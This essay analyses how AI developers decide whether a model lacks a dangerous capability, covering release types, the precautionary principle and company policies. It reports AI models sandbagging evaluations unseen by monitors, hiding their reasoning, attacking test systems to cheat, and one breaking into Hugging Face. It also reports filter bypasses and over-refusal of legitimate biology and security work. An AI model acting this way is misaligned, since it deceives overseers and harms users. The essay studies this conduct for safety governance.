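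Theft turns any of these arrangements into something like an open-weight release, except that the thief decides who gets the model. Suppose the two-period example includes a 10% chance of theft, and a stolen model with the capability does the full 400 of harm. The value of a release that the developer can withdraw drops from 14.5 to 13, and the value of waiting drops from 9.5 to 7.5. Waiting doesn't protect against theft, because thieves can steal an unreleased model.

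### Whether the evidence required should depend on the release

Under the loss-ratio rule, the same model can require different evidence for different kinds of release. In the example, a permanent release is 380 worse than waiting if the capability is present and 10 better if it is absent. The loss ratio is therefore 38, and the developer should release only if the probability that the capability is present is below about 2.6%. For a release that the developer can withdraw, the figures are 90 and 10, so the ratio is 9 and the limit is 10%. A developer that puts the probability at 5% has enough evidence to offer hosted access but not to publish the weights.

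Whether a capability is absent is a fact about the model and does not depend on the developer's plans. But as with Jeffrey's polio vaccine, the developer can report the same 5% in both cases and draw different conclusions about what it may do. Each declaration of absence should therefore specify the kind of release it covers.

The type of release also affects which capabilities must be shown to be absent. For a hosted model, the developer can test the system that customers will use, with its safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend testing for anything a well-resourced group could get the model to do through further training. They would also set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, partly because more people can modify open-weight models and nobody can monitor their use.

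If testers have already retrained the model as an attacker would, their score includes much of what modification adds. The possibility of modification should not then also lower the threshold, because that could count the same danger twice. Losing the ability to monitor and recall the model is a separate reason for a lower threshold, because no capability test measures that loss.

Release plans can also change. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights 11 days later. Evidence sufficient for hosted access might not have been sufficient for publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues include a change in the type of release among the events that should prompt developers to test again.

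### Testing when no control will remain

Tse and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, propose that developers attack their own models before publishing the weights. They would have testers retrain the model for harmful purposes, edit its weights and alter its internal activity. They say this tampering gives a closer estimate of the worst case than prompting alone, though methods invented later could still exceed that estimate.

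A small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can use the model to write those examples. Removing dangerous material from the original training data is a more effective safeguard, because further training cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. Users can still supply the missing information through a search tool.

Developers should also compare the model with what is already available. If attackers can cheaply get the same help elsewhere, releasing one more model adds little risk. But Tse and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable. They recommend full open release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the original model and for versions without safeguards. In less clear cases, they suggest starting with restricted access. With GLM-5.3, vetted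 security partners tested the model first, broader hosted access followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes deciding in stages how open a model should be, based on demonstrated safety.

Releasing in stages leaves more time to stop, but the last step is still permanent. The framework also calls for an overall judgment of capability, likely attackers, the setting and society's resilience, without a separate test for each. This is reasonable given how little anyone can measure, but it gives a developer that wants to publish considerable freedom to conclude that publishing is allowed.

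Failures in testing matter more when no one can correct them later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A company hosting such a model might still notice the capability in use and withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model could only warn people.

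### When delay is also irreversible

Waiting can cause permanent losses too. A patient who needs a heart may die while doctors repeat their tests on a donor. A withheld model might have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, and a careful developer that waits may lose its lead to a less careful one. Sunstein writes that courts applying American environmental law normally blocked projects to prevent irreparable harm, but made an exception if, for instance, closing a logging road would keep crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread.

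This is a serious problem for the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures before a danger is certain. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong version "leads in no direction at all," because regulation, inaction and everything in between carry risks. He argues that the principle seems helpful only to people who ignore some of those risks.

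In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel calls the broader criticism the dilemma objection, which holds that the precautionary principle is trivial in its weak versions and contradicts itself in its strong ones. Some defenders reply that the principle should apply only when the evidence of harm passes a minimum level. Steel answers that the evidence of harm from the precaution itself may also pass that level.

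Per Sandin replies that context determines which danger counts. Giving a surgical patient antibiotics is a precaution against infection, even though overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring the resistance, and Holm, in *Reply to Sandin*, also argues that considering context does not remove the paradox.

Others argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. Steel objects that this cannot justify regulation, because regulating is also an act and may cause harm. The argument works better when a developer is deciding whether to release its own model, since publishing the weights is an act and withholding them is usually an omission. Steel's objection still applies if a government forbids the release.

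Stephen Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe with little sacrifice, and any alternative might allow one. Steel replies that such cases are too easy to help us decide harder ones. Few AI releases would meet Gardiner's conditions, because withholding a useful model usually means giving up substantial benefits and does not stop others from building a similar one.

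Under Steel's own solution, a version of the principle may justify a precaution only if that same version does not also count against it. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the least burdensome. A rule against any step that might lead to a death would fail the test for brain death, because both organ recovery and endless delay could lead to one. A rule to choose a reversible release when a permanent one might cause a catastrophe could pass, unless there were comparable evidence that withholding the weights might also cause one.

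In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein also accepts a narrower principle, under which regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should accept some loss to keep the ability to prevent it later. Whether waiting is worthwhile then depends on how large that loss is. In the two-period example, waiting gives up the first period's benefit, but it is still better than permanent release unless the delay causes more than 9.5 of further losses, nearly a whole period's benefit.

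Whether real delays do that much harm depends on whom they hold back. Commey argues that withholding a model may delay defenders more than well-funded attackers, who can steal a model or find a substitute. If these attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute and defenders take about 17 months, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack access after a year. Immediate release would therefore help a larger share of the defenders, but it would also help casual attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model.

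Commey compared four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions, all of which included a cost for being unable to recall open weights. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted open release in 6.8%. Irreversibility alone therefore does not determine which policy is best. The percentages are not probabilities, and they changed considerably when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions.

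Hosted access weakens the objection to delay because it gives people most of a model's benefits while the developer continues to learn. The objection is stronger when users need their own copy. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models refused because the events contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers.

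## How AI developers decide when a capability cannot be ruled out

When tests leave a developer unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability, the developer can apply safeguards as if the capability were present, or proceed as if it were absent until better evidence arrives. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each applied safeguards under such uncertainty at least once. Their policies differ on how much doubt makes this mandatory, and Anthropic's also differs from one capability threshold to another.

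### The three policies

Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still the newest version in early November. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example of a threshold** | AI research: models could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Critical level in cybersecurity: a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | Biology: a model helps people with modest resources enough to add severe expected harm |
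| **When the evidence is unclear** | Depends on the threshold | Has applied stronger safeguards when it could not rule a level out | An alert leads to a response plan |
| **Margin below the threshold** | None for AI research, though the policy suggests that earlier thresholds may be sensible | Safeguards for the High level apply before a model reaches Critical | Alert levels below the dangerous level |
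| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies, which review the case for safety |
| **What could change a decision** | More testing, or a revised threshold | More testing | A closer assessment after an alert |

Google DeepMind's alert levels are the clearest buffer of the three. A model that reaches an alert level may not have reached the dangerous level, but the company must still plan a response. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It released the model with extra protections while it continued its assessment.

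Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers new chemical and biological weapons capable of damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. To cross it, a model must let a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If each new model were compared with the previous one instead, every step could look small and no model would ever cross the threshold.

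The threshold for AI research is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (nine times nine). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet the threshold, because it may not double the rate of progress.

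The effect of uncertainty depends on how a threshold is defined. The threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that could *plausibly* carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, so a model can reach it even if nobody knows whether it has the ability. For the AI research threshold, Anthropic must first determine that it observes or expects a doubling of progress, so the threshold isn't crossed while it is uncertain whether progress has doubled. Once Anthropic has made that determination, it need only be plausible that automation is largely responsible for the doubling.

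Staff experts draft the risk assessment, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether it is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive the decision afterward. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway.

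Anthropic has added some checks on these two executives. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

### Decisions made under doubt

#### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had warned that the next ones might, and it used the time after that warning to prepare.

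Anthropic kept the new restrictions narrow. They targeted extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and jailbreaks that reliably extract such help. They were not meant to stop a user from learning a single well-known fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic expected its filters to block some harmless questions and moderately increase its computing costs. Narrow safeguards make false positives less harmful, which raises the loss ratio, so even a fairly small probability of danger can justify them.

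ASL-3 also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, stealing them would take a long time, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Instead, the protections became standard, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to maintaining or improving them.

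Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Opus 4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. In its update log, Anthropic called the change minor and said the previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research objected that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it.

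Deciding that a capability may be present protects people only if the safeguards work. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that summer that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for 11 months, and it raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

#### OpenAI's "High" designations

OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold in biology, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry, and in August it did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5. In both cases the company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that help.

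The phrase "treated as High" is useful because it makes clear that OpenAI applied the safeguards without knowing whether the model had the capability. OpenAI took the same approach in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

Saying that a capability "cannot be ruled out" can leave the question open indefinitely. Once the safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to pay for studies that would show whether the model needs them. This may not matter much for biological capabilities if each new model is more capable than the last, since the next model may need safeguards that the current one does not.

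#### Claude Opus 4.6

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic instead declared that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, which was called AI R&D-4 at the time. It acknowledged that the judgment was subjective and increasingly difficult.

If Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain in writing how it had reduced them. It wrote such a report anyway, because when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it had promised a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than that one.

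This is a sensible way to deal with a judgment that nobody trusts, because when a requirement is easy to meet, a company can meet it without settling whether it applies. But the approach covers only the part of the requirement that the company chooses to adopt, and Anthropic's formal position was still that the capability was absent.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version described the AI research threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." Readers pointed out that this could refer either to progress in AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers, and in April the company specified that it meant capabilities. In May it revised the CB-2 threshold. Two declarations made a few months apart that a model is below "the threshold" may therefore refer to different thresholds. American and British doctors have the same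 difficulty when they compare declarations of brain death, but their definitions change over decades.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a developer deciding that it could not rule out a dangerous capability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company had concluded the previous night that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. No earlier model had reached that level.

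OpenAI acted before it had a firmer result. It moved testing into isolated environments with restricted network access, encrypted and guarded the model's weights more closely, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also set up monitors that read the model's reasoning during training and testing and alert security staff so they can interrupt dangerous activity. These early precautions made sense because a model with these skills could do damage before its release, as IM1 did in July when it broke into Hugging Face's systems.

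The company resolved the doubt in less than four weeks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold, and described the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and along the way it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
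- In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI could settle the question this quickly because the answer was yes. It had not said in its August announcement what result would have led it to withdraw the warning.

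The finding also meant that OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, rather than that Astra lacked the ability. In a set of attempts to extract forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and warned other users that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Those interruptions are false positives that burden individual users, even though the designation of the model was correct.

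### What the latest documents claim

#### Biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, on November 9, 2026. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on two difficult scientific problems within 16 hours. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

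| Suggests greater ability | Suggests the model is below CB-2 |
|---|---|
| Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without it | The model overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant |

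The low feasibility scores are the strongest part of this case, because CB-2 requires an end-to-end result, and a team with an impressive but unworkable plan has not replaced a world-leading specialist. The estimates of time saved are weaker evidence either way, since graders and participants had to imagine how the work would have gone without the model.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what higher number would have reversed it. That is a fair complaint, because unless someone specifies beforehand which feasibility score would cross the threshold (6, say), readers cannot tell how surprising a 3 would be from a model that had the capability, and so cannot estimate the result's likelihood ratio. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it did harm, and describes the decisions in all these risk categories as "a function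 of vibes," though he thinks the vibes are usually good.

MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the decision on the previous model, Mythos 5.1, also noted how much that decision depended on studies with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of, in which a model designs RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. Human studies are closer to the real threat, but they are hard to run quickly enough to keep up with new releases.

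#### AI research

The decision about AI research is much more contentious. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, and that AI had made its internal research significantly faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company did not yet believe this research was moving twice as fast as it would have without AI. It kept its risk estimate at "low," but its best tests based on set tasks were no longer informative because the models did so well on them.

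By early November the company had told potential investors, in the registration document for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three other judgments followed within a week:

- On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central finding as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.
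- On November 6, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.
- On November 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the company's decision on biology but rejected this one.

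If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in the policy's example, METR's range would run from about 17-fold to 729-fold, with the threshold at 81-fold. The true pace could therefore be well below the threshold or far above it. Anthropic has legitimate reasons to hesitate. The policy compares current progress with the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, and METR's comparison period may not match that. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

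But that uncertainty is a poor basis for declaring the threshold uncrossed. Suppose METR's estimate implies roughly even odds that progress has doubled. Under the loss-ratio rule, the company could then justify declaring the capability absent only if a false negative were no worse than a false positive. A false positive would mainly commit the company to more security work, closer logging of its research and outside review, much of which it already plans. Missing a real doubling seems worse, because every other dangerous capability could then arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for, which is the reason the policy gives for watching AI research so closely.

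Anthropic's policy does not require this calculation, because the test is whether the company has determined that the threshold is met. METR's estimate would almost certainly have been enough to treat the threshold as met under a rule that counted a capability as present whenever it could not be ruled out, like the one in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

#### Hidden abilities and misalignment

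Developers word their claims more cautiously when the question is whether a model might be concealing something. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument into eight claims and attaches a degree of probability to many of them. For instance, models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities," and unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely." The first limitation listed is that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Jeffrey would have approved of stating probabilities this way, because readers with different stakes can each decide whether "unlikely" is good enough.

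Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." The warning applies to the results of a test modeled on the Hugging Face intrusion. The test gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of cases and Astra in none. The difference is large and probably real. How confidently we can conclude that Astra's true rate is close to zero depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and on whether Astra recognized them as tests, which the card acknowledges is possible.

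The card also reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform on evaluations, could do so without the monitors noticing, and that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Even so, a developer can no longer rule out deliberate underperformance in a model of this kind because nothing suspicious appeared in its reasoning. This has little bearing on Astra's hacking ability, which OpenAI did find, but it weakens any claim by the company that the model lacks a capability.

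### What the law requires

No law in force in Europe or the United States specifies how strong the evidence must be before a developer declares a capability absent. The closest thing to such a rule is the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

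Signatories to the code must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and allow a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after testing. They must also explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The second requirement resembles what Barrett and colleagues recommended to Google DeepMind. The code lets developers choose the size of the margin, so two companies could comply with very different margins.

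California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish how it sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, follow what it has published, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that makes an honest and reasonable mistake in declaring a capability absent therefore does not break the law.

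Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A decision that departs from the policy therefore does not automatically violate California law, even though the public debate is mostly about the policy.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have had to decide how much doubt was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to the California law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

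### Whether the evidence supports the conclusions

Since the law leaves the standard of evidence to developers, outsiders can judge a declaration only by what the developer publishes. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued in June 2025 that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support their claims. Models often scored well on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the companies declared them safe without explaining how a safe model could score that well. Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were failing to draw out their models' full abilities and published too little for anyone to tell how serious the problem was.

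The December 2025 scoring of safety frameworks found weaknesses at an earlier stage, in the policies themselves. It rated 12 companies against 65 criteria, and their scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or specified a level of capability at which they would pause development. Without a stated risk tolerance, nobody can say how small the remaining probability of danger must be before a capability is declared absent.

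Anthropic has since answered part of Stein-Perlman's complaint. It now gives arguments as well as scores in its Risk Reports, and in its card for Mythos 5.1 it named the weaknesses that it thought kept the model below CB-2. Setting out its arguments also made them easier to criticize. When METR reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research, it found another problem besides the miscounted survey answer and the small sample. Anthropic had addressed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate research, but had overlooked the danger that AI might speed research up substantially long before replacing the researchers. Nine months later, Anthropic, METR and Cotra are disagreeing about that kind of acceleration.

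METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to take into account the revisions Anthropic planned after the review, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. If a survey is weak evidence, correcting how it is presented does not make it stronger.

Mowshowitz raises a similar objection to the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complaining that at several points the company concedes a problem with its reasoning and then leaves the conclusion unchanged. A conclusion can still hold despite an admitted problem if the remaining evidence is strong enough. But an evaluator who lists the ways a test could have missed a capability should also say how much each one raises the odds that the capability is present, because listing them makes the report more candid but does not by itself make the declaration more cautious.

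The rules for outside review are improving faster than they are being used. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a full external reviewer can have no financial interest in the company, needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and may publish anything except confidential information. The trust gained the power to request reviews in April 2026, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not used that power for the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review of one section by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expect different terms in future.

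## Whether doubt should count as presence

When tests cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a cautious developer can treat the model as having it. Anthropic had such a rule until February 2026. Version 2.2 of its policy required the company to show, after comprehensive testing, that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold without surprising advances in techniques for improving finished models. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold."

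The rule put the burden of proof on absence, but it did not count every doubt as presence. Anthropic only had to show that the capability was unlikely, and it could skip comprehensive testing for a model that was not notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. For automated AI research, the company also considered the threshold ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models pass this easier test, it can no longer be used to rule out the threshold.

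Physicians follow a stricter version of the rule and do not declare death until they have resolved any doubt about the examination. Doubt about a patient usually lasts hours or days, but doubt about a model's abilities can remain after the model is retired.

The rule makes sense if missing a capability would do far more harm than a false alarm, if developers can bear the burden of the safeguards, and if the people judging the evidence do so honestly. The first two conditions both affect the loss ratio. Suppose a missed capability would do 1,000 units of harm. If a safeguard such as a content filter causes a loss of one unit, the developer should apply it whenever the probability of the capability is above about 0.1%. If the safeguard causes a loss of 100 units, as a long pause in development might, the probability would have to exceed 10%. A 2% chance would therefore justify the filter but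 not the pause.

### What a miss could cost

The first condition is probably true for biological weapons, although the evidence is mostly about what could happen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, and argues that access to a leading model could speed them up.

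Common Dreams, quoting NBC News, describes five cases, made public by Anthropic in September 2026, in which suspicious researchers tried to use the company's models. Anthropic suspected that they had ties to a government or military in a banned country, had deliberately hidden who and where they were, or both. In one case, they tried to get Claude to complete a grant application for work on repeatedly mutating chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic said it had blocked the attempts, and completing a grant application is far from making a weapon, so these cases are better evidence of interest than of how much damage a missed capability would do.

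The loss ratio includes only the harm that safeguards would prevent, and determined attackers can sometimes get around them. In the comments on the LessWrong essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a tester said that finding a general way past Anthropic's biology filters took roughly 40 hours of work. Anthropic fixed the flaw after the testers reported it. Forty hours is very little for a weapons program, but another participant noted that an attacker who has to send many queries to find such a method is easier to catch.

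### What safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a filter detected one, the system passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but thought misuse could be catastrophic. It also said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

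In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a narrower filter, which reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests. By the company's later standard, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. These switches still happened for questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not rely on Fable 5. Some of their work really is dangerous. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

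Anthropic said the new filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research questions. It did not give a miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made misses more common.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* measures both kinds of error using 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that look like research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as concealed hazards. A refusal from such a system is no evidence that the task is dangerous, and the system does little to justify the legitimate work it blocks. Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer quoted by the company, described the daily experience of using leading models in May 2026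 as "one of frustration."

These results probably understate what the filters can do, because the test's designers disguised every hazard and plainer requests should be easier to catch. But they show that a safeguard can refuse many harmless requests without giving much protection. Most of the refusals came from filters that acted before the model began reasoning about the task, and models with room to reason showed some ability to recognize more of the real threats. Better filters could therefore reduce both errors, and treating doubt as presence would then block less harmless work.

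Comparable figures for security work are harder to find, and the best evidence is anecdotal. After the July intrusion, for example, Hugging Face's staff turned to an open-weight model because other models had refused their requests.

All these figures describe individual requests. If a developer wrongly treats a whole model as dangerous, every request its safeguards block is a loss with no benefit. If the model really is dangerous, legitimate users lose just as much, but the public gets some protection in return.

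### Karnofsky's grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the first policies of this kind in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the rewrite that ended the old rule. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that the rule failed because a developer can lose the ability to show that a risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high.

Biology was the main example. Nine months after Anthropic found it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite the wet-lab trial it had supported. Karnofsky had once imagined a single line that developers would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to persuade governments to act, but there turned out to be a wide grey zone instead.

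Unequal losses would produce a grey zone even if the tests were excellent. With a loss ratio of 1,000, a developer should act on a probability of 0.1%. A government asked to halt an industry may want a probability above 50%. Any estimate between those figures would then justify action by the developer but not by the government. Better tests would move some models out of this range, but for others a probability of 5% might be the right answer.

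The grey zone matters little when safeguards impose little burden, and Karnofsky does not object to the biology filters. But at the next level, Karnofsky understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once models could greatly accelerate AI research or help state weapons programs. Anthropic's leaders thought such models might well arrive within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much.

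Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. Its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity, and it would lose influence, because a proposal to end the race is most credible from the company in the lead. Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause in some future situation, but he opposes promising one in advance.

The prediction that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings is plausible but largely untested. OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra is a partial counterexample, since the company soon confirmed the capability. But hacking tests can give a clear answer quickly, and OpenAI paused only some of its internal work. A company would have a much harder time keeping people's attention if it stopped all development over a biological risk that nobody could confirm for years.

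### Pressure on the people who judge

The old rule also gave Anthropic's assessors a strong reason to find a capability absent. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have greatly damaged the company, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in it. He felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not believe the company made unreasonable decisions.

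This is good evidence that the pressure existed, since an employee has little reason to invent it, but weaker evidence that the pressure had no effect. People who shade a judgment in their employer's favor often don't notice, and doubtful cases leave the most room for it. The third condition therefore becomes less secure as the consequences of a finding become more expensive, so a rule meant to prevent false negatives can encourage them.

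Anthropic gave a similar account of the rewrite, though it put more emphasis on politics. It called the range in which it could show neither safety nor danger a "zone of ambiguity," and said that this uncertainty weakened its case when it asked other companies and governments to act. It also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" according to the research organization RAND.

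Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations keep the burden of proof on developers, who should make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises to meet that standard itself, and to delay development if necessary, when it is "in the lead". This means that it has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In other situations it may pause but has not promised to.

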